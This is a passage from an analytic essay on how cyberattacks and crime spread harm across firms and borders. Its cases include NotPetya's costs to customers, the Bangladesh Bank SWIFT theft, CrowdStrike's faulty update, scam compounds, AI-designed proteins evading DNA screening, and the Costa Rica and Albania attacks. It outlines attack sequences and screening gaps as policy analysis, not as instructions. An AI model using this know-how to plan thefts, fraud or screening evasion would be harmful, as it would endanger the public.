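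### What the victims' customers lost

NotPetya never infected the computers of most Maersk customers, but their goods were stuck in Maersk's ports. To measure what such customers lost, Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies hit, using a database of business relationships. They then compared these firms' profits from 2014 to 2018 with those of firms in the same industry, country and size group that had no link to a victim.

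Suppose two American makers of medical equipment have had similar results for years, but one ships with Maersk and the other with a rival line. If the first does worse after the NotPetya attack of June 2017, the attack is the likely reason. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It suits NotPetya because a manufacturer's choice of shipping line has little to do with its own computer security, so the customers who suffered weren't simply those with poor security.

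The customers' annual operating profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of the typical profit in the sample. A customer with $1 billion in assets and $50 million in profit would have lost $13 million of that profit. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.5%.

Customers who could buy elsewhere suffered least. Those with five or more suppliers in the victim's industry had no measurable losses, while those with one to four lost 2.9% of assets. Losses were also larger where the victim made something specialised. The number of suppliers wasn't assigned at random, so firms with many suppliers may also have been better managed in other ways. But the result is what one would expect if customers were harmed because the victim failed to deliver goods.

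Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. The affected customers spent their cash and drew on existing bank credit lines, at somewhat higher interest rates, and didn't cut jobs or investment. In the six months after the attack, they added 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the victim's industry than similar firms did, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the attacked supplier. The economy was growing at the time and credit was easy to get. In a recession, the same shock could have spread further.

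The best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies lost. Crosignani and colleagues kept the fourfold figure in the journal version, *Pirates without borders* (2023), but it is less reliable than their other findings. Taking 1.3% of the customers' profits in the 2020 paper's summary statistics reproduces the $7.3 billion, but the drop they measured was 1.3% of assets. Applying the drop to assets gives nearly $120 billion a year, which isn't believable either because it is about twelve times the White House estimate for all of NotPetya's damage. The comparison weights every firm equally, so it may reveal little about the largest customers, who own most of the assets. The evidence that customers lost money, and that spare suppliers protected them, is much stronger than the evidence for any total.

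The database also covers mostly large listed firms. The head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers alone had lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody repaid.

### Which steps AI could speed up

No AI was involved in NotPetya, but AI would probably help an attacker most with preparation. The attackers had to break into Intellect Service, understand a large accounting program well enough to hide a back door in it, and test the result. They could send commands to M.E.Doc's customers at least 74 days before they used that access to destroy anything. Models that can complete a simulated takeover of a company's network could shorten the break-in. Attackers might also no longer need a leaked government tool such as EternalBlue, because models can now find serious flaws in operating systems.

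AI would have done little to speed up the spread, which took seven minutes at Maersk. AI could matter more in ordinary intrusions, where a person moves from machine to machine by hand. According to CrowdStrike, an American security company cited by Adrian and colleagues, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer in 2025, 65% less than a year earlier.

AI could also help defenders at this point. Idaho National Laboratory counted 102 traces that the attack would have left before June 27, and judged about 20 of them fairly easy to notice. An AI system that continuously reads a network's records might have detected some of them during the five days when the infected update sat on Maersk's server. The small software company would also have needed such a system, running earlier.

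### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Payment networks connect institutions more tightly than software does, because a message from one institution makes another pay out money. In February 2016 thieves tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending payment orders through SWIFT, a cooperative whose messaging system more than 11,000 financial institutions used for international transfers.

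Reuters journalists Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft that year. The central bank had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand switches that cost $10. The thieves obtained a SWIFT operator's login, installed six kinds of malware and practised for more than a week. At the receiving end, PCIJ (2020), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, found that someone had opened the accounts for the stolen money in May 2015 and left them unused for nine months.

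On the evening of Thursday, February 4, just before Bangladesh's weekend, the thieves sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps dollars. The New York Fed rejected all of them because they didn't name the banks that would pass the money on. The thieves added the missing details and resent the orders, and five went through automatically.

| Amount | Where the thieves sent it | What happened |
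|---|---|---|
| $20 million | A supposed charity in Sri Lanka | The payment was cancelled and the money returned |
| $81 million | Four accounts in false names at a bank in Manila | It disappeared into casinos, and about $15 million came back |
| $850 million | 30 further orders | The New York Fed did not pay |

Luck saved most of the money. The Sri Lankan order misspelled "foundation" as "fundation", according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, and Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, asked Bangladesh Bank about it. The Manila accounts were at a branch on Jupiter Street. Jupiter was also the name of a tanker and a shipping company, both unrelated to the theft, that were under American sanctions against Iran, so New York Fed staff looked harder at the remaining orders.

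The New York Fed had good reason to be suspicious. In the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none were to an individual. Then 35 arrived in one morning, most of them to individuals. A rule to hold any payment to an individual would have stopped the four that succeeded, but the Fed usually looked for odd patterns a day after paying.

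Staff in New York sent a query that Thursday, but it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka. The thieves had also disabled the printer for SWIFT messages, and their software altered SWIFT's program to hide the evidence, according to research by the defence company BAE reported in Fortune (2016). By the time Bangladeshi officials realised what had happened, it was Saturday and the New York Fed's staff were off work. The officials emailed an address that nobody read at weekends, and rang and faxed weekday numbers. The New York Fed did not confirm that it had alerted the receiving banks until four days after the theft began.

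In 2018, American prosecutors attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking team (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*). Bangladesh's investigation has produced no result. On November 25, 2026, the police missed the court's deadline to submit their report for the 100th time (bdnews24.com, 2026), and about $66 million was still missing.

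Bangladesh Bank was a poorly protected member of a worldwide network, but it was mainly a target rather than a route to other victims. The thieves stole the bank's own money, and no other central bank lost anything. Its weakness mattered to others because it showed that a stolen login in Dhaka could trigger payments in New York, and that thieves could try the same thing through any other weak member.

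### Rules for every member

Swift denied responsibility for how Bangladesh Bank had set up its equipment, but it then began to impose security rules on its users, a change that the consultancy Elevate Consult attributes to the theft. Swift's Customer Security Programme requires every institution on the network to put protections in place and confirm each year that it has done so. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory protections and six recommended ones, according to Deloitte. Supervisors can see the results, and so can other banks if the institution gives them access.

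This resembles the airline association that Kunreuther and Heal proposed. If a bank can see that a partner lacks basic protections, it can examine the partner's payments more closely or stop dealing with it. SWIFT is a hub that a poor country's central bank can hardly do without, so it can demand more of its weakest members than neighbouring states could.

The rules have limits. Someone other than the people responsible for the equipment has to check the institution's answers, but Swift's *Helping customers strengthen their cyber defences* allows the institution's own auditors to do it. The check is also yearly, while attackers may use a new flaw within days. And the rules apply only to each member's own equipment, so they could have kept the thieves out of Bangladesh Bank but wouldn't have made the New York Fed question 35 strange payments.

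### How trouble could spread through finance

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF think the danger from AI comes more from familiar attacks that reach many institutions at once than from new kinds of attack.

A breach can spread through the cloud platforms and software that banks share. If attackers find a flaw in one of these, they can use it against many banks in the same few days, which would be a common-mode failure. AI makes this more likely because it lets one attacker work on many targets at once.

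Besides using the same software, banks rely on the same few companies for services. Suppose 50 banks use one company to check customers' identities. If that company fails, none of the 50 can open accounts or approve large payments, even if their own systems are working. A bank that has signed up with two such companies may believe it has a backup, without knowing that both run on the same cloud.

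Loss of confidence can spread without any technical connection. Suppose a bank holds a tenth of its deposits in cash or assets it can sell at once. A convincing fake video shows its chairman announcing a freeze on withdrawals, and customers try to take out 15% of deposits in an afternoon. The bank can't pay them all, even though nobody has broken into its systems. Customers of similar banks may then do the same. Adrian and colleagues expect such deception to do the most harm when markets are already under stress.

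Their examples of disruption that spilled into core markets are the failure of TARGET, the system for large euro payments, in February 2025 and a problem with CHAPS, its British equivalent, in 2023. Both were technical faults. No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis, and the NotPetya attack helps to explain why. It did great damage to industrial companies, but their customers coped partly by borrowing from banks that were still working. An attack that stopped the banks would cut off that credit, so NotPetya's limited economic effects are weak evidence that the effects of an attack on finance would also be limited.

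### When the centre fails

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security program, which runs deep inside Windows. The computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. It disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

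The CrowdStrike failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that crises spread through weakly protected members. The victims had paid for one of the best security products on the market, while a town council with no protection kept working. CrowdStrike itself had good defences, and no one had broken in. WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, groups the failure with attacks on suppliers because it spread in the same way, through an update that customers trusted.

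An organisation that installs every update immediately is safer against attackers but more exposed to its supplier's mistakes. Automatic updates protected web-hosting companies' customers from the PHP flaw in October 2026, but an automatic update also caused the CrowdStrike failure.

A series of failures in November 2026 also began with strong institutions. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and America's National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. On that account, each organisation failed on its own, not through a cascade or a common-mode failure, and each had so many users that one fault could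 disrupt daily life.

AI could still contribute to outages indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to install more security fixes as it finds more flaws. The director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for the National Security Agency's outage, though Microsoft said its own outage was not caused by AI. If haste becomes a common cause of outages, the best-staffed organisations may be the most exposed, since they install the most fixes the soonest.

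### Weak firms with wide reach

The CrowdStrike and November outages show that a hub can cause widespread damage without involving a weak member. But intruders often reach hubs or large companies through a weak point that looks minor.

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth, handles about 15 billion medical transactions a year. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to get in through a remote-access page that didn't require a second proof of identity. They locked its systems, and clinics and pharmacies across the United States couldn't bill insurers for weeks. Change Healthcare's parent is so wealthy that a list of vulnerable links based on wealth would leave the company out, but that one weakly protected page made it vulnerable.

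WeLiveSecurity reports that the intruders who attacked Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 reached the British carmaker through one of its IT service providers. Its factories stopped for about five weeks, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that the company could support its suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found no harm to the suppliers of NotPetya's victims, perhaps because those suppliers could sell to someone else. A firm that makes seats for one car model has nobody else to sell them to. A breach can therefore harm a company's suppliers as well as its customers, depending on who has an alternative.

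Infections can also spread from one supplier to another. Attackers corrupted the installer of X_TRADER, a program for financial traders, and an employee of 3CX, which makes telephone software, downloaded it in 2022. This gave the attackers access to 3CX, which they used to corrupt its own product. Investigators uncovered the chain in 2023, and WeLiveSecurity calls it the first documented case of one supply-chain attack causing another.

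AI software also depends on small suppliers with many users. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. They got the credentials to publish it by corrupting Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran while building their software. The malicious versions searched computers for passwords and access keys. A small team maintained LiteLLM, but a great many programs fetched it automatically, much as Ukrainian businesses fetched updates to M.E.Doc.

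M.E.Doc and LiteLLM therefore fit both accounts of where the danger lies. They were dangerous because they combined poor protection with many dependants. Better security at Intellect Service would have stopped NotPetya at the start. If ten competing tax programs had each served a tenth of Ukrainian businesses, the same break-in would have reached far fewer of them. Both suppliers would also have ranked high on Heal and Kunreuther's measure, the harm a firm passes on to others. Intellect Service would not have been near the top of a list of the weakest firms or a list of the biggest.

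National weakness played a smaller part than Pauwels's argument suggests. Many Ukrainian businesses depended on one program, and the country had a powerful enemy. Bangladesh's central bank was badly protected, but it bore the loss itself. The other cases began in rich countries or in software projects with no particular nationality.

Famous cases can't show how often weak suppliers endanger others, though. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) compares seven landmark incidents in fields such as retail, logistics, energy and healthcare. This is a sensible way to learn how such attacks work, but incidents become landmarks because they reach many people, so the sample overrepresents hubs. Suppose 20,000 small suppliers are broken into each year and each break-in costs their customers $250,000. The total would be $5 billion, close to Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike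 failure, but hardly any of the break-ins would make the news.

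## How weak enforcement in one place endangers others

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank and the attackers who corrupted M.E.Doc had to break in, but others can do harm without a break-in by using places where rules are missing or nobody enforces them. A fraud gang can rent offices in a town where the police leave it alone, and a person who wants dangerous DNA can look for a company that doesn't check its orders. Most of the people endangered live elsewhere. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are now the clearest example of the "fertile operating grounds" that Pauwels warned of.

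### How the compounds found shelter

A scam compound is a guarded group of buildings where people defraud strangers online, often in shifts around the clock. In what criminals call pig butchering, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them to a fake investment site that displays rising profits until the victim tries to withdraw them. Other victims click on an advertisement. An Australian couple with master's degrees and long experience of the stock market lost more than $2.5 million that way while looking for a low-risk pension investment, as Gil recounts in *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* (2026).

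Many compounds stand in special economic zones, where a government relaxes taxes and rules to attract foreign investors. Bruno (2026) argues in *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia’s Special Economic Zones* that private administration and light inspection suited criminals as well as investors. The Golden Triangle zone in Laos, which dates from 2007, has its own security force and border controls. Zhao Wei, the Chinese businessman who controls it, has been under American sanctions since 2018. When the pandemic emptied the casinos of Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in 2021, criminals used the buildings for online fraud and held trafficked workers in the staff dormitories.

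In Myanmar, civil war sheltered the compounds. Two of the best known, Shwe Kokko and KK Park, lie just across the border from the Thai town of Mae Sot, in territory that Myanmar's central government doesn't effectively control. The Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with the army, earns about $192 million a year by leasing out land and supplying guards. The compounds drew electricity and internet connections from Thailand, and some later used Starlink satellite terminals. Patrick found that criminals do best in states of middling strength because they need banks, roads and telephones. The Myanmar compounds could operate in a lawless area because they used the utilities of a functioning neighbour.

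In Cambodia, which has had no civil war in recent decades, corruption played a larger part in letting scam centres operate. Victims told the UN human rights office that police entered compounds and took payments from managers, and that immigration officers who seemed to be working with recruiters hurried them through the airport, according to UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026). At a centre in Manila, a few hundred metres from government offices, investigators found a logbook listing the politicians, municipal officials and police officers the bosses had entertained.

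The Diplomat (2025) complained that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which has published the main estimates of the scam industry's size, avoided mentioning the collusion of local elites because it depends on the cooperation of member states. UNODC's 2026 assessment, however, calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region, according to The Straits Times' *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*.

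### Forced labour and AI

At least 300,000 people work in these operations, according to estimates that the UN human rights office considers credible. Some know what the job is when they apply, but many answer advertisements for office work and find on arrival that managers take their passports, charge them for their own recruitment and beat those who bring in too little money.

One Thai victim had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid being fined, beaten or sold to another compound. Estimates put the revenue of compounds in the Mekong region at more than $43.8 billion a year. If 300,000 people brought in all of that, each would bring in about $400 a day, so the victim's quota was roughly 24 times the average. Hardly anyone could have met it for long. A quota that workers nearly always miss also helps managers, because each fine adds to the debt that keeps workers there.

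AI makes these workers more productive. Translation software lets them write to victims in languages they don't speak, and chat tools suggest replies, so an untrained recruit can follow a tested script and still respond to what the victim says. Image generators produce the profile photographs, and other programs alter a face or voice during live calls. Some gangs also use the kind of software that sales departments use to track customers, to record how far along each victim is.

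Scam gangs still recruit people for work that AI does badly. UNODC found advertisements for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an October 2026 advertisement offering a "model" $4,000 to $5,000 a month for night shifts in Pakistan. A Cambodian analyst who has read thousands of these notices says the terms are typical of jobs that involve appearing on video calls in romance scams.

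AI's larger effect may be to make gangs smaller. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to start, because the founders can buy stolen data, scripts and money laundering through the messaging service Telegram. UNODC expects criminals to adopt AI agents that find victims and hold conversations with less supervision. A gang that needs 15 people instead of 1,500 doesn't need a walled compound or, perhaps, a friendly militia. Fewer people would then suffer forced labour, but the gangs could work from an ordinary flat in a well-policed country.

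### Where the money goes and who loses it

Laundering usually begins when the victim makes a bank transfer or buys cryptocurrency. The scammers convert the money into stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, and pass them through dozens of accounts. Brokers in Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines then exchange the tokens for local cash or Chinese renminbi without asking who the customer is. Alternatively, someone deposits the money at a casino, bets a little of it and withdraws the rest as winnings. The remaining money goes into property, luxury goods and legitimate businesses.

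Specialists do much of the laundering for a fee. One payments firm linked to Huione, a Cambodian group, agreed to handle $2 million from fraud for 10.5%. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit found that the Huione network had laundered at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. These firms are hubs themselves, since thousands of scammers depend on them. Telegram removed Huione's marketplace in 2025, but in late 2026 Le still found Chinese businesses selling laundering services on the app.

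UNODC (2024) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, which Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports as at least a tripling. Losses have certainly grown, but it is unclear by how much. The high end of the range rose about threefold and the low end nearly fivefold, but the lowest figure for 2025 is only 2.4 times the highest for 2023. The later estimate also covers Australia and New Zealand, and press accounts differ on whether it includes all scams or only those run by Southeast Asian gangs.

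In April 2025 UNODC estimated the gangs' annual profits from hundreds of large scam centres at just under $40 billion, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* (2025).

Residents of China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses in the region, billions of dollars in each. The regional total excludes Americans, who lost more than $10 billion in 2024 by the US Treasury's estimate. Residents of the country where the gangs operate often lose the least, because the gangs avoid targeting them. In October 2026, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners who had moved their equipment from Cambodia into a rented hotel and avoided Vietnamese victims and staff so as not to attract attention. Raiding such an operation does little for the host country's own citizens, and the officials who protect it may lose income.

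### What the crackdowns achieved

Foreign pressure eventually changed that calculation. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on people and companies they linked to the compounds, and in July 2025 Cambodia began a nationwide crackdown. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives the government's results up to October 2026:

| Measure | Official result |
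|---|---|
| Sites raided | 972 |
| Foreigners sent home | 23,760 |
| Suspects charged and in custody | 5,032 |
| Casino licences revoked or suspended | 28 |
| Money frozen in bank accounts | More than $300 million |

The figures may not be fully reliable. Báo Gia Lai's *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report, says the same Cambodian commission counted 5,778 people charged and in custody by the end of September, more than the commission announced for the end of October. The 23,760 foreigners are about a quarter of the 100,000 people commonly estimated to have worked in Cambodia's compounds.

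In August 2026 Cambodia's government announced that no scam compounds remained. Four months earlier Amnesty International had identified 86 in operation, up from 53 the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). The government also reports closing 86 large centres, but it isn't clear whether they are the same ones. The watchdog CyberScamMonitor had confirmed 182 sites and had evidence of about 300, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown*, published in La Nación.

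By all accounts the large compounds have mostly closed. Tens of thousands of workers were freed, although many ended up on the streets without papers or money. Cambodia extradited several alleged bosses to China and brought cases involving 15 officials and police, but critics told the Associated Press that the political and business elite who had financed and sheltered the compounds remained untouched. The $300 million in frozen bank money is also only about a week's revenue for the industry in Cambodia, based on the estimates Bruno cites of $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year. The government has separately announced that it seized assets worth $1 billion from a single network.

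The operators scattered, and Cambodian officials warn that gangs now work from rented houses, guesthouses, cafés and vehicles. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners in the first months of 2026, and local researchers thought relaxed visa rules, good telecommunications and weak enforcement had attracted the gangs. Le also lists Timor-Leste, Nigeria, Georgia and Croatia. UNODC calls this "jurisdiction shopping". One of its analysts, quoted in Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), said the compounds "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped".

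At least one gang seems to have left Cambodia before the nationwide campaign began. Madagascan authorities, working with the US Department of Justice, dismantled 13 compounds in August and September 2026. According to IANS's *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown*, the department thinks one group set up in Madagascar in early 2025, probably after earlier police action drove it out of Cambodia. Its alleged leader had first visited Madagascar in 2024. Three Brazilian workers moved there from a Cambodian compound in May 2026, partly because of police action and partly because of the fighting between Cambodia and Thailand, according to an FBI court document. UNODC said in April 2025 that police pressure was pushing gangs abroad, and that the industry was also spreading because it was growing.

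Breaking a compound into smaller sites can increase the total amount taken from victims. In an invented example, a compound takes $10 million a year, and police have a 50% chance each year of finding and closing it, so on average it lasts two years and takes $20 million. A crackdown splits it into five houses that take $1 million a year each, which at first halves annual losses. But if police have only a 10% chance each year of finding and closing a given house, each lasts ten years on average, and together the houses take $50 million.

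Nobody yet knows whether total losses have fallen since the crackdown. UNODC's latest estimate covers 2025, and Cambodia's campaign reached full strength only in early 2026. An analyst's judgement that none of the operations stopped could be true even if the gangs now steal less.

### Why most DNA companies screening isn't enough

Biologists often order genes instead of extracting them from an organism. They send a company the sequence, a long string written in a four-letter alphabet, and the company makes the DNA and mails it to them. A careful company first checks that the customer is a genuine researcher and compares the order with the sequences of dangerous germs and toxins.

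Much of this checking is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association founded in 2009, have agreed to screen both orders and customers. By a widely quoted estimate, they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They have had to build some of the screening tools themselves, because government lists of dangerous agents aren't organised by sequence. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the consortium compiled a shared database, and in 2025 it created a separate body to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that every screening system should catch.

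Screening a high share of DNA sales protects less than it seems to. Suppose ten companies sell DNA, nine screen perfectly and one doesn't screen at all. If a malicious customer chooses a company at random and gives up when refused, screening stops nine attempts in ten. If the customer can keep trying after each refusal, they will eventually reach the company that doesn't screen, and screening stops nothing. Raising the number of careful companies from five to nine would then make no difference, while persuading the last one would stop every attempt, which makes screening nearly a pure weakest-link good.

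If every refused order led the police to the malicious customer, the same nine companies would again stop nine attempts in ten, because the customer would get only one chance. Most of that protection disappears when companies refuse orders without reporting them.

When a company screens alone, its staff must investigate false alarms, its legitimate customers wait longer, and a rival that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner. The screening benefits people everywhere, most of whom are not the company's customers.

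Someone who buys DNA still needs skill, equipment and time to turn it into a working toxin or germ, and probably few people have all of these and want to hurt others. No known attack has used DNA ordered from a synthesis company. But a single successful attack with a contagious germ could kill far more people than any scam, and AI may reduce the skill required.

### The test of the screening software

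AI can also weaken the screening itself. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI protein-design tools can propose such sequences, which is useful in medicine but could defeat software that recognises dangerous proteins by how closely their sequences resemble known ones.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann saw the problem in 2023 while preparing for a biosecurity meeting. They led a confidential two-year project and published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The team used AI tools to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern, and thousands of the new versions got past the screening programs that DNA companies rely on.

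Before publishing, the researchers told the industry consortium and government biosecurity experts in confidence what they had found and worked with them on updates, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Security researchers handle serious software flaws in much the same way. After the updates, the programs still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that the team judged most likely to keep working.

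The tests took place entirely on computers, as Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the undetected designs would have been harmful. Many altered proteins don't work at all, which makes the original result less alarming than the count of thousands suggests. The lack of lab tests also makes the 97% less certain, because the ranking of designs by danger was a computer prediction. The 97% is the share of designs the software recognises, not the share of malicious people it would stop.

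The update protects only the companies that install it, and companies that don't screen have no software to update. As with the PHP flaw, slow companies will run old software for a while. AI design tools keep improving, so the industry will have to update its software again.

### The rules in four jurisdictions

US policy on synthetic DNA has worked mainly through conditions on research funding. A White House framework of April 2024 told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, before the rule had taken much effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and strengthen its enforcement. They missed the deadline. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 repeated the aim and proposed that companies share information about suspicious customers. Because the duty falls on federally funded buyers, this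 approach does not cover privately funded customers or companies that sell only to them.

Britain issued guidance in October 2024 on how sellers of synthetic DNA should screen orders and customers, but following it is voluntary. The European Commission went further in December 2025, proposing a Biotech Act that would make such screening mandatory. The proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

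China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, provides for the state to trace purchases of listed equipment and biological materials. The law itself doesn't create a general duty to compare DNA orders with dangerous sequences. Some large Chinese companies screen orders anyway as members of the industry consortium, and they have foreign customers who expect it.

Under the four approaches, a company's duties depend on where it is based, who funds its customers' research and whether it has joined an association. Because customers can order by post from abroad, a strict rule in one country does little to stop a malicious buyer who can use a supplier in a country with looser rules.

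### Where tighter rules reduce harm and where they move it

Scam gangs can move more easily than DNA companies. A gang's main assets are its people, contacts and methods, all of which can cross a border in a week. Raids that take away only its buildings set the gang back, and may end some frauds permanently, but leave it with those assets. La Nación reports that Cambodia has asked Interpol to help find 29 ringleaders, which suggests that many of the important people left before the police arrived.

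Scam operators can replace a raided building more easily than seized money. American authorities seized about $52 million in cryptocurrency in a single day during the Madagascan operation against 13 compounds, or some $4 million per site. Cambodia has frozen bank accounts holding about $300,000 per site raided. The comparison is rough, because many of Cambodia's 972 sites were small and the government has taken other assets too. Delphine Schantz, who heads UNODC's regional office, also wants police to learn to trace and confiscate cryptocurrency. "Disruption alone does not work," she said, according to CoinGeek's *Southeast Asia scam losses reach $114.1B*.

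Some workers freed from scam operations return home with debts and a knowledge of fraud that they can sell to local criminals. UNODC has seen this pattern in Africa and the Balkans. Ugandan survivors described former captives who struggled with debt at home and then went to work for Chinese scam bosses in Madagascar. Paying for freed workers' travel home and clearing their debts might prevent more fraud than another raid.

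A DNA company will usually follow a rule that a large market imposes on its suppliers, because it has laboratories, staff, a reputation and legitimate customers to lose. An American funding condition can therefore change how a company in Asia works if that company wants to sell to American universities. Swift's security rules similarly reach banks in countries that would never have written such rules themselves. Scam gangs have little reason to comply with rules like these, because they have no legitimate customers to lose and can shut down and reopen in a guesthouse.

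If strict countries tighten their rules on selling synthetic DNA and some suppliers elsewhere stay outside those rules, malicious buyers may take their orders to those suppliers, where nobody will notice the orders. There is no evidence that this has happened, but refused orders rarely become public, so there would be little evidence if it had.

Partial enforcement works better against scams than against the misuse of DNA, because the harm from scams adds up victim by victim. If a crackdown closes ten gangs and seven reopen at half their former size, victims lose 65% less. A DNA-screening rule that covers nine out of ten companies will stop impulsive and careless people, but the person most capable of causing a catastrophe is also the most likely to look for the tenth. To stop that person, a government has to find out which companies still don't screen and which countries they operate in.

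## How a crisis in one state draws in others

Scam gangs and DNA sellers that don't screen orders can harm people abroad without involving the victims' governments. A local failure becomes an international crisis when it draws in other states. Suppose hackers cut off the electricity in a small country. Its government may ask a larger state for help, and an ally may have promised to treat an attack on the country as an attack on itself. The government may also retaliate, possibly against the wrong country. Neighbours that draw power from the same grid may lose power too, whatever any government decides.

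Mistaken blame for a computer intrusion nearly had consequences in February 1998. Intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Within weeks, investigators had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

### Costa Rica, 2022

On April 17, 2022, Conti, a criminal group reportedly based in Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, reports that the attack disabled the online tax and customs systems. Conti demanded $20 million not to publish stolen tax returns and company records, and the government refused to pay. On May 31 a second group, Hive, attacked the Social Security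 Fund, which runs public health care, and demanded $5 million. The fund had to shut down all its critical systems, including patients' digital records.

The attackers targeted 27 public institutions. More than 3,000 teachers went without pay until the government arranged advances. Q Costa Rica, reprinting an article from WIRED, reports that international trade stopped, hospitals and clinics rescheduled more than 30,000 appointments, and staff went back to pen and paper. CCDCOE dates the end of the disruption to late June, about ten weeks after it began, but the news report it cites appeared on June 17, so the disruption may have ended later.

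The most quoted cost, $125 million in the first 48 hours, comes from the country's foreign trade chamber, which published it two days after the attack began. Some of the trade counted in that figure probably went ahead later. World Politics Review put the government's losses at hundreds of millions of dollars and expected the government to recover part of the money once systems were working again.

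On May 8 the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency, the first by any country over a cyberattack, and said Costa Rica was in a "state of war". Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain provided technical help. The United States also offered $10 million for information identifying Conti's leaders. The Associated Press's *Costa Rica under assault is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks* reports an argument that the United States should get involved even when an attack doesn't directly affect American interests, because ransomware gangs disrupt a digital economy everyone uses. In January 2023 European and American authorities shut down the ransomware gang Hive.

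Other states therefore responded to the request by assisting with repairs and policing. The gangs wanted money and had no dispute with Costa Rica's neighbours. Costa Rica had no foreign government to retaliate against, although Conti had publicly sided with Russia that February. The systems that failed mainly served one small economy, whose foreign customers could wait or buy elsewhere. If the gangs had disabled the canal in neighbouring Panama, which carries roughly 5% of the world's seaborne trade, many more governments would have had an urgent interest in the outcome.

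### Albania, 2022

Albania's crisis had more ways to grow because its opponent was a state and Albania belongs to NATO. *Iran's Balkan front* (Zaimi, 2022) traces the crisis to an American request to take in the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group then in Iraq. Romania refused because it feared the security consequences. Albania agreed, and more than 2,000 members began moving there in 2016.

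On July 15, 2022, hackers took down Albanian government websites and services, about 14 months after entering the government's network. Mandiant and Microsoft investigated for Albania, the FBI and CISA investigated separately, and all concluded that Iranian state hackers were responsible. Mandiant's experts thought the motive was to punish Albania for sheltering the MEK, an Iranian opposition group. Iran denied involvement.

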